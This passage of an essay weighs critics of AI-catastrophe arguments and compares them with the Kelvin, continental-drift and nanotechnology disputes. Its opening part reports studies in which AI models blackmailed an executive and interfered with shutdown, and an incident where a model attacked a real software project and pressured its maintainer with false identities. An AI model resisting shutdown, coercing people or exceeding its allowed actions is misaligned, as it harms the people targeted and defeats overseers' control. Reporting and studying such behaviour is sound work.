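Since 2025, researchers have put language models into situations where Omohundro would have expected trouble. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested sixteen models from several companies as email assistants at invented firms. In one scenario, the assistant learned from the firm's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

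Instrumental convergence explains only part of this behavior. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the models that their replacement would have the same goals, and many models still used blackmail. A robot that cared only about chess would have no reason to stop a replacement that cared about chess just as much. The models may have reasoned badly, valued their own survival, or acted out a familiar kind of story.

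The scenario was also artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. That year, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared research on AI "scheming" with the 1970s experiments on whether apes could learn language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and attributed human traits to the animals too readily.

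Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested shutdown more directly by giving models a series of simple mathematics problems and warning them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was. In a larger follow-up, the highest interference rate for any combination of model and instruction wording was 97 per cent.

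Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because the instructions told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When the researchers made clear that accepting the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. Palisade also tried clearer wording and found much less interference, though some models still interfered.

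A confused model can still reason instrumentally. If it keeps the computer running because it thinks finishing the problems matters most, it is doing what the chess robot does. But if one clear sentence is enough to stop it, the drive is weak, as Grace suggested it might be.

The most serious case began by accident during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings that October in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", and said that the attack had done no harm. When its researchers replayed the situation, the model attacked about as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test as when not told. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

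Mythos 5 could also give the right answer but then didn't act on it, so it is hard to take the comfort Thorstad took from GPT-4o's answer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The result calls for caution because the institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

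These tests support Thorstad's second claim, that AI agents will sometimes pursue convergent means, including at other people's expense. They give much less support to his third claim, because harming a stranger to finish a task is evidence of poor restraint but not of any interest in controlling the world.

### What is left of the early claim

Most of these objections needed nothing that was unavailable when Omohundro and Bostrom wrote:

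| Objection | First possible | First made |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure to pursue goals consistently may be weak | 2008 | 2013, by Armstrong and colleagues; Grace generalised it in 2022 |
| Agents may want power without sacrificing everything else for it | 2008 | 2013, by Armstrong and colleagues; Thorstad developed it later |
| Rationality with random desires favours few of Bostrom's means | 2012 | 2024, by Gallow |
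| Counting reward functions doesn't predict behaviour | 2019, with the theorem | 2024, by Thorstad |
| Power can't rank most options unless we know the goals | 2008 | 2025, by Tarsney |

Omohundro's version fails as a general claim about sufficiently advanced systems of any design, because it depends on assumptions that he didn't prove and that needn't hold for every design. Bostrom's version holds in a weaker form. Many agents with goals in the outside world will have some reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Real models have now acted in these ways, but how strongly they do so depends on their training and instructions. Predicting catastrophe requires the stronger claim that most such agents would take everything they could, which no one has established.

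Hardly any of the early outside critics tested the instrumental convergence argument, and Hanson more or less took it for granted. The first two objections in the table came from people who thought AI was dangerous, and who published these objections alongside the claim that critics kept failing.

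## Whether better critics changed anyone's confidence, 2018 to 2026

Most of the strong objections to orthogonality and instrumental convergence appeared after 2015, so believers have since had better critics to respond to than Brooks or Searle. Ben Garfinkel, who was among the earliest, took his doubts directly to believers in a talk to effective altruists in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He said that the published case for an AI catastrophe still consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Hardly any sceptical expert had written a point-by-point critique of it, yet people were changing careers because of it.

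Garfinkel wasn't telling them to stop. He thought AI safety was still one of the best fields to work in, and that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on it with the very long term in mind. (He later added that *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 film about a talking baby who is also a boss, had probably cost more than all such research put together.)

Ben Garfinkel described his change of mind in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Reading *Superintelligence* had drawn him into the field, and he had found its main argument convincing. By the time of the interview, his probability of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He compared the argument to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. Such gaps leave the theorem unproved but don't show that it is false, because someone may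 be able to fill them.

Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, asked whether it had been reasonable to feel "pretty certain" because five years had passed without a persuasive counterargument. Armstrong had made the same inference in 2013. Garfinkel answered that Hanson, Katja Grace and the writer Brian Tomasik had all published substantial critiques, but that for some reason few people seemed to have read Grace's or Tomasik's. He also warned that a community that had overlooked the gaps in its old arguments might be just as bad at assessing new ones.

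Søren Elverlin answered the 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video, recorded over two sessions of an online reading group on AI safety. He complained that in a spoken interview it is seldom clear which passage is being criticised, and said that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Where Elverlin was right, Garfinkel's objections fail the test that an objection must target a premise the argument uses. Lempel pointed Elverlin to four written versions of Garfinkel's views. He had seen them and dismissed them early on, which he said "might have been a mistake". Lempel doubted that he would find time to watch the videos.

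### Why strong critics were scarce

In 2019, the machine learning researcher David Krueger responded on LessWrong to the 2018 talk. "We have no good critics," he wrote, meaning that he knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. Somebody then asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics becomes substantial evidence for a position. The best answer was that a lack of criticism is strong evidence that 2 + 2 = 4, because so many people rely on the sum, but weak evidence for a claim that few people know or care about.

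Krueger's explanation was that critics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously wrong that a detailed reply didn't seem worth their time. Garfinkel added that sceptics from outside AI were afraid of sounding ignorant and didn't want to become experts. The record supports both explanations, since Kruel's respondents mostly sent a few sentences and Ng's best-known criticism is a remark about Mars. But the community was also slow to encourage the outsiders who did come forward. In Krueger's thread, a machine learning engineer with a doctorate in semiconductors offered to argue the sceptical side. A member replied that serious critics should expect to keep defending their criticism, preferably for years. Another participant, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces, found it frustratingly hard to get anyone to criticise them.

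Vague concepts also made the critics' task harder. Garfinkel's example was Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, which has only three steps and a conclusion everyone knows is false. By his account, nobody could say clearly what was wrong with it until about 1900, when mathematicians had the necessary concepts. Even excellent critics could take a long time to find a flaw in a longer argument about "intelligence" and "goals" whose conclusion might be true. Clearer writing was not enough, however, as Chalmers found when most of his commentators ignored the premise he had called weakest.

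Some potential critics changed sides. Somebody who replied to Krueger gave Karnofsky as an example, and thought that anyone who studied the case for AI risk would probably find at least one of its several arguments convincing. If so, the shortage of critics would be a sign that the case is strong. But the reply named no other converts, and Garfinkel became less worried the more he studied the case. Garfinkel voiced his doubts while working at the institute Bostrom had founded. Working within the field may have made critics like him easier to overlook, because a reader searching for critics would look outside it.

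Another participant in the thread thought the best criticism came from insiders, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who broadly accepted Bostrom's arguments but disagreed about many particulars, some of them important. Christiano still considered AI an existential risk, but he expected it to improve fairly gradually, and his reasons should have troubled anybody whose confidence in premise 7 depended on a fast takeoff.

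Garfinkel also thought deference had been a problem. People who noticed a gap in the arguments assumed that somebody better informed had already filled it, perhaps in a private document. Others took the arguments' wide acceptance as a sign that experts had checked them thoroughly. In the discussion after the interview, Wei Dai objected that he and others on LessWrong had pointed out problems long before, and Garfinkel agreed that he had not been the first. So strong objections were scarce partly because nobody wrote them, and partly because people didn't read or trust the ones that existed.

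Lempel also wondered whether he should have taken the poor objections to *Superintelligence* more seriously. Garfinkel was torn: he thought an objection the book already answers deserves little weight, but that people's sense that something was wrong was still evidence, particularly since it seemed more common among those who knew machine learning. He would give such intuitions more weight when the argument against them relies on concepts nobody understands well.

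### Opponents who had months to argue

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice tried to get the two sides to persuade each other. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) says that participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what others would forecast. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. "Few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

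Some of the reasons for the lack of movement were mundane. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they looked for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where no result would embarrass them for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

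The institute's next attempt, in April and May 2023, involved fewer people and gave them more contact with each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

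| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
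| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimated odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Not all of this small convergence came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4.

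Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also agreed almost completely on premise 4, that people will build sufficiently capable systems. They disagreed about premises 6 and 7, which concern how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise found that the two sides differ more over causes and forecasts than over morals.

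The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

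These results bear on one part of the detection probability, the chance that readers recognise a real flaw. Capable people spent weeks on the subject, understood their opponents and hardly moved. If either group exposed a serious flaw in the other's reasoning, the other group mostly failed to recognise it. Believers who remain convinced after months of argument with good critics have therefore learned little from the fact that they remain convinced, and neither have sceptics. (The institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, so newcomers might have moved more.)

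People may also be unable to express very low probabilities precisely. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that members of the public who gave their estimates of extinction risk as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put it about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a much smaller effect among experienced forecasters, but the form of the question may still have influenced a sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent.

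### New reasons for the same worry

In 2018 Garfinkel suggested watching for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI risk stays constant while its reasons change. Krueger thought this apt, and wrote that MIRI's case increasingly relied on two newer arguments. One is that training might produce an AI containing an optimiser that pursues its own goal. The other is that neural networks learn concepts that look like ours but are badly flawed. Krueger thought both arguments were good but far from conclusive.

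Nobody had examined the newer arguments very closely either. Christiano had described a more gradual disaster in a blog post called "What Failure Looks Like". Hanson replied that this was a familiar problem in economics, in which someone you hire, such as a doctor or mechanic, doesn't quite serve your interests. He said that nothing in that literature suggests the problem gets worse when the person you hire is smarter. Christiano responded, but the exchange then trailed off. Garfinkel thought somebody should at least go through the economics properly if people were going to change careers because of such an argument.

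Changing one's reasons for a belief can be rational. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10, and the old argument multiplies them by 10, bringing her to 50 per cent. If critics then show that the argument should only have doubled her odds, she should fall to about 17 per cent and return to 50 per cent only if a new argument multiplies her odds by 5. If her confidence never dips, either she already had the new argument or she isn't responding to the criticism. One defender of the field argued that the new arguments add premises to orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so the old case was incomplete rather than mistaken. That is fair, but an incomplete case supports less confidence than a complete one.

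Garfinkel believed that confidence had dipped. He recalled that a few years before 2020, people wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, because human-level AI might arrive before they finished. They also felt that every existing criticism was weak. By 2020, average views were less gloomy and more people expected gradual progress. He thought a 2018 post by Christiano against fast takeoff had been influential, but that Christiano could have written it in the mid-2000s. Since no new evidence explained the whole change, Garfinkel concluded that "something went wrong, epistemically", although he wasn't sure what. The mistake could have been in the earlier views or in the move to the newer ones.

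A colleague at his institute remembered it differently. In the colleague's account, staff at important organisations were already saying in 2017 that the field had moved on from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture, and hardly anyone had changed their mind since. Instead, younger people had arrived who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI. The colleague had shared an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong, and had never discussed the subject with them. So a community's average confidence can fall even if critics persuade almost none of its members.

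A few people did report changing their estimates. After reading *Superintelligence*, one listener to Garfinkel's interview had put the chance of a takeoff lasting under six months happening this century at 50 per cent. That estimate had already fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent before the interview, which lowered it to between 5 and 20 per cent.

### Objections to Yudkowsky since 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and in early 2023 he made a similar case on a podcast. Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the attack on counting arguments, answered the podcast claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope called himself an "alignment insider" and put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent.

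Pope's most important objection was to an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people ended up wanting ice cream. Yudkowsky inferred that developers who train an AI for one thing will get an AI that wants another. Pope replied that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through how brains learn and which experiences they find rewarding. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't learn to care about it. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network that makes the decisions, and an AI will probably have a concept of human values before its training ends. People like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, so Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour.

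This is a strong objection to one of the main reasons for thinking premise 6 nearly certain. It gives less reason to think the danger is small, because developers often don't know what they are rewarding, as Pope partly acknowledged. Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which a model could cheat on programming tests, shows what can happen when developers reward something they didn't intend to.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relied on parables where it needed evidence. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail, flattery and praise of Hitler, as signs of "alien drives". The essay points out that these are human vices. It also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away the good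 behaviour of existing models as possible role-play, reasoning that could cast suspicion on anyone's good behaviour.

The book argues that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anybody, and AI systems at a similar stage would give developers time to find and fix problems. This objection is good but not new, since Hanson made a similar point about testing in 2008. It shows that the book hasn't justified near-certainty, but the danger could still be large, because human vices could do enormous harm in a system far more powerful than any human.

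The three critics run Mechanize, a company whose stated long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. One reader said this made it hard to believe they were arguing in good faith. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money depends on people fearing AI. A third thought those salaries were unremarkable for the AI industry, but that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. A financial interest is a reason to check whether critics have left out awkward evidence, but it doesn't make their objections wrong. Armstrong wanted critics to have a strong motive to find a flaw, and a financial interest gives them one.

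In 2026, a LessWrong member compared "AGI Ruin" with how AI had developed. The reviewer still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list but had become much less impressed by his reasoning, because so much of it depended on undefined phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". The reviewer thought Christiano's reply, published a week after the original, had held up better. For example, Christiano had foreseen that companies would train AI on many short tasks and that AI would first speed up research by working alongside people.

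Commenters disputed much of this. One agreed that Christiano was ahead but thought the gap was small, since Christiano had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another suggested that the danger might stay near zero through many generations of models and then rise steeply once a system could escape control. If so, several years of gradual progress and mostly harmless models are little evidence either way, because they are about as likely if Yudkowsky is right as if he is wrong. After another objection, the reviewer agreed that one section had attacked a straw man and promised to remove it.

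### Critics or AI progress?

The reviewer's opinion changed mostly from watching real models and only partly from reading Yudkowsky's critics, and it changed more about Yudkowsky's reasoning than about the danger. Since 2022, it has often been difficult to tell how much a person's views changed because of arguments and how much because of events. The earlier shift towards expecting gradual progress is better evidence that criticism can change minds, because Garfinkel could find no new evidence large enough to explain it. Newcomers may explain part of that shift, though.

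AI progress has also changed people's views in both directions. GPT-4 made some worried forecasters less worried because governments started to pay attention. Christiano had long expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. The 2026 review praised his forecasts over Yudkowsky's, but at about the same time, a commenter on the review reported that he now gave this only a 40 per cent chance, which moved him closer to Yudkowsky's view on the speed of AI takeoff.

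The tournament allows a more systematic check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3 per cent likely.

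A sceptic who was relying on slow progress should therefore be more worried than in 2022. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters who did well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The sceptics of 2023 had already put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 90 per cent. They said theoretical arguments seldom persuaded them, but they would change their estimates if AI systems showed dangerous abilities or sought power in harmful ways.

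## Three earlier controversies: the age of the Earth, continental drift and nanotechnology

It will take decades to learn which forecasters of 2022 and 2023 were right about AI. In some older disputes we already know the answer, so we can compare what the critics achieved at the time with what turned out to be true. Lord Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth was wrong, though it survived thirty years of criticism. Critics raised a correct objection to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, but the continents do move. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley never settled their dispute about molecular machines, but it is relevant here because it concerned the kind of technology that Yudkowsky expected an AI to use against us.

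### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Many British geologists of the 1850s wrote as though the Earth's past had no limit. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this contradicted the laws of thermodynamics, because a hot planet loses heat and can't have been losing it forever. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he used the heat loss to estimate when the crust had solidified.

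Kelvin pictured a ball of newly solid rock, equally hot throughout, whose surface suddenly becomes cool and stays cool. The cold spreads inwards by conduction, and takes four times as long to reach twice the depth. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), compare this to putting a roast turkey in a freezer. After five minutes the outer centimetre has cooled, and after twenty minutes the outer two. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature just below the surface rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness today gives the age:

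t = T² / (πκG²)

Here T is the initial temperature, κ is the thermal diffusivity (how readily heat spreads through the rock), and G is the temperature gradient at the surface. Kelvin took T as 7,000 °F, or about 3,900 °C, and G as 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth, or 0.00036 °C per centimetre. Eremenko (2021), in *Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth*, gives his κ as 0.012 square centimetres per second. T/G is then about 10.8 million centimetres, and

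t = (1.083 × 10⁷)² / (π × 0.012) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 99 million years

Kelvin's own figure was 98 million. Because the formula squares both T and G, modest errors in either matter a great deal, and measured gradients ranged from 1 °F per 110 feet to 1 °F per 15 feet. He therefore allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million years. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, traces what happened to that range:

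| Year | Kelvin's estimate, in millions of years |
|---|---|
| 1862 | 20 to 400, probably about 98 |
| 1868 | no more than 100 |
| 1876 | no more than 50 |
| 1881 | 20 to 50 |
| 1897 | 20 to 40, and nearer 20 |

Kelvin had a good reason for part of this narrowing. Experiments in the 1890s showed that a typical basaltic rock is thoroughly liquid at 1,300 °C, and reducing the assumed initial temperature to a third reduces the calculated age to a ninth. But he also stopped allowing for what he didn't know, and by 1897 he was describing conditions on the Earth "half an hour after solidification".

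Kelvin's second argument was based on the Sun. Gravitational energy was the only adequate source of sunlight anyone could think of, and it would last a few tens of millions of years. Both arguments were wrong, for different reasons, but England and colleagues think their rough agreement strengthened his confidence.

### Thirty years of failed objections

Kelvin's critics were able people. The biologist Thomas Huxley warned in 1869 that mathematics can't improve the data fed into it, but he could not fault the physics. James Croll, who studied past climates, pointed out in 1877 that failing to think of another source of solar heat didn't prove there was none. In 1878 the engineer T. Mellard Reade showed that plausible changes to Kelvin's data and assumptions gave ages from 25 million to 1.6 billion years. Archibald Geikie, a leading British geologist, said in 1892 that he could hardly doubt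 that the physical argument had a flaw, but did not pretend to know "where it is to be found".

None of them offered a rival calculation of how the Earth had cooled. Geologists did estimate its age from the thickness of sediments and how fast they build up, and many of the results were near 100 million years, which seemed to confirm Kelvin's earlier figure. Burchfield found that many of these geologists had assumed from the start that Kelvin was about right and had chosen values for their uncertain quantities to fit. For nearly 25 years, others cited Geikie as an independent authority on the date, though he had accepted it from Kelvin and had not yet published his own calculation.

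In 1881 the clergyman and geophysicist Osmond Fisher came close to finding the flaw in Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. He argued that the crust rests on a layer that can flow, in which case the limit would not hold, but he never calculated an age himself.

In 1894 Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, used Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age to argue against natural selection. John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, then reworked the calculation. He kept the mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat travels equally easily at every depth. If the interior conducted heat ten times as well as the crust, the age would be 56 times greater. Convection would have an even larger effect. Suppose 50 kilometres of solid rock lay over a churning fluid. The fluid would keep bringing hot material up to the base of the rock, so the cooled layer would stop thickening and the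 temperature gradient would stay steep. The gradients Kelvin used would then fit any age up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin replied in 1895, in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, with new measurements. Basalt and marble conducted heat about equally well at different temperatures, and quartz and rock salt conducted it less well when hot. He also noted that Perry had since corrected his mathematics, cutting one of his multiples by more than two thirds. The measurements were a good answer to the suggestion that hot rock conducts better, but they did not address convection. Kelvin conceded to Perry that underground heat alone might allow 4 billion years, but said the Sun still ruled it out.

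Kelvin was sure that the Earth's interior could not flow, because the tides showed it was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years. He referred to one of Kelvin's favourite demonstrations, in which a layer of shoemaker's wax seems solid, but over a year corks float up through it and bullets sink.

Historians differ on how much attention Perry got. Burchfield describes geologists and biologists who welcomed his letters, and Geikie soon wrote that physicists would probably concede more time. England and colleagues stress that hardly anyone took up Perry's reasoning, and that biologists who used his conclusion admitted freely that they couldn't follow the argument for it. These accounts are compatible, because people took Perry's work as a reason to doubt Kelvin but ignored what he had suggested about the inside of the Earth. Kelvin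 himself adopted the American geologist Clarence King's estimate of 24 million years.

Radioactive dating settled the question, and the accepted age is now about 4.5 billion years. Geologists at first resisted the new dates, which far exceeded the 100 million years they were used to. They had been right that Kelvin's estimate was wrong, but their own was about 45 times too small.

Kelvin's main error in calculating the Earth's age was assuming that heat escaped only by conduction, and Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees. Adding radioactive heat to his calculation hardly changes the result, because conduction can bring out heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years. Many people nevertheless still blame his ignorance of radioactive heating. The physicist Ernest Rutherford helped to spread this story with an anecdote about a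 1904 lecture, where he noticed the elderly Kelvin glaring at him and tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered". Kelvin's estimate for the Sun did fail because of an unknown source of energy, as Croll had said it might.

Someone who reasoned in 1893 as Armstrong did in 2013 would have seen that three decades of objections from eminent scientists had failed to refute Kelvin, and would have been badly misled. Kelvin's critics were unlikely to find the flaw in his argument because most of them did not examine the assumption that was wrong, just as most early critics of AI risk ignored the premises about what goals AI systems would have. Finding the flaw did not require a new discovery, since convection was already ordinary physics in 1862.

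The case also supports Garfinkel's view that people's sense that an argument is wrong can be evidence even when they can't identify the mistake. But Geikie's doubts came from the rocks, which recorded more change than he could fit into 20 million years. Nobody in 2014 had comparable evidence that advanced AI would be safe. Kelvin's critics also had to challenge the most famous physicist in Britain, whereas many experts who ignored the Singularity Institute didn't think it worth their time. Both situations make a refutation less likely, but a reader has to look for different signs of each.

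### Wegener's continents and Jeffreys's objection

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes the evidence available by then: the coastlines fit together, and distant continents have strikingly similar fossils and rock formations. Wegener suggested two forces that might move the continents, a slight push towards the equator caused by the Earth's rotation and a tidal pull from the Moon and Sun.

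Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, showed in the 1920s that these forces were far too weak to push continents through the solid rock of the ocean floor. A tidal force strong enough to do so would soon have stopped the Earth from rotating. His objection was correct, and nobody has since shown that either force could move continents.

Jeffreys's calculation should have reduced confidence in drift, but how much depends on what else might move a continent. Suppose a geologist in 1925 thinks drift is as likely as not, and that if the continents do move, there is a 40 per cent chance that one of Wegener's forces moves them. Ruling out those forces multiplies the odds of drift by 0.6, so the geologist's probability falls from 50 per cent to about 38. It would fall to 5 per cent only if the geologist had been about 95 per cent sure beforehand that nothing else could move them. The calculation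 gave no reason to be so sure, but Jeffreys dismissed the whole theory. Inside Science quotes him as writing that it "explains nothing we wish to explain".

Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who had pioneered the radioactive dating of rocks, soon suggested another cause. In a 1927 talk, published in 1931, he proposed that radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly churning, and that the currents carry the continents along. This was close to what Perry had imagined in 1895, and Jeffreys's calculation about tides and rotation did not apply to it. Wegener mentioned the idea in 1929.

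Holmes could not test his proposal, and part of it was wrong. According to *How Misconceptions on Heat Flow May have Delayed Discovery of Plate Tectonics*, continental rocks contain more radioactive elements than the ocean floor, so geologists wrongly assumed that hot currents rise under the continents and sink under the oceans. They did not seriously consider the opposite until Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed it in the 1960s.

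England and colleagues think geologists would have accepted drift sooner if they had listened to Perry, because it would have been hard to maintain that continents can't move once people knew that the solid Earth flows. That is plausible, but Jeffreys rejected convection too. According to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, some American sceptics in 1974 were still citing his claim that a law about how rock deforms was "fatal" to it.

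### Why American geologists rejected drift

The best-known confrontation over continental drift was a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926. The organiser favoured drift, but several prominent Americans attacked it, including Rollin Chamberlin. His father, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, had criticised Kelvin in 1899 for presenting assumptions as certainties.

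Historians have often said that the symposium turned American geologists against Wegener. In *American Intransigence*, Robert Newman disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively. He also argues that the papers against Wegener were not good enough to justify rejecting every theory of moving continents. If he is right, the criticism behind the rejection was much weaker than its reputation suggests.

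Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, points out that American earth scientists were united against Wegener's theory while their European colleagues were more receptive. The usual explanation for the theory's rejection is that Wegener had no convincing mechanism, but Jeffreys's calculation was the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so it can't explain that difference. Americans were also dissatisfied with their existing theories. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes the geologist Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

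Oreskes attributes much of the difference to ideas about method. Thomas Chamberlin had taught American geologists to consider several hypotheses at once and to distrust anyone attached to just one. That habit helped him see that Kelvin was overconfident, but it also made Wegener, who wrote like an advocate, look unscientific. Pellegrini (2019) reviews other explanations, including American chauvinism and the lack of any good way to test the theory.

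Henry Frankel, who wrote a four-volume history of the controversy, is kinder to the geologists. In his account, drift and its rivals all faced serious unanswered difficulties for decades, so a reasonable person could prefer any of these theories. This changed in the 1960s, when surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the ocean ridges, as one would expect if new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. Within a few years, most geologists accepted that continents move.

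Some objections to AI risk resemble Jeffreys's. Hanson disputed that a single project would suddenly take over the world, and Loosemore disputed that a machine would put everybody on a dopamine drip. Even if both were right, an AI could still cause a catastrophe in another way, so sceptics who treated either objection as refuting the danger made the same mistake as Jeffreys.

But Wegener had fossils and matching rocks, which were evidence that the continents had moved, whatever the cause. An AI catastrophe would be in the future, so it could not have left evidence of that kind. In 2013 the case for expecting one consisted mostly of descriptions of how it could happen, so refuting a description weakened the case more than refuting Wegener's mechanism weakened his. Believers who replied that a scenario was only an illustration needed to describe another way a catastrophe could happen and give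 reasons to expect it, as Holmes did for continental drift.

### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in the 1980s that people could build "assemblers", machines that would make things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He set out the physics in a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. He had also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might get out of control, and the computer scientist Bill Joy raised the same concern in *Wired* in April 2000.

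Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was the leading scientific spokesman for the American government's nanotechnology programme. In September 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley worried that Joy's fears would threaten the programme's funding. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an opponent of Smalley's.

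Smalley had two objections. First, an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site, perhaps a dozen or so. This would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. Second, the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, carry out precise chemistry without them. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter and three more from the exchange between Drexler and Smalley that December. An illustration beside the letters showed how Drexler thought a machine could add carbon to a surface. The machine would push a reactive molecule into a strained bond, twist the molecule a quarter turn to break one of its two bonds to the tool, and pull to break the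 other.

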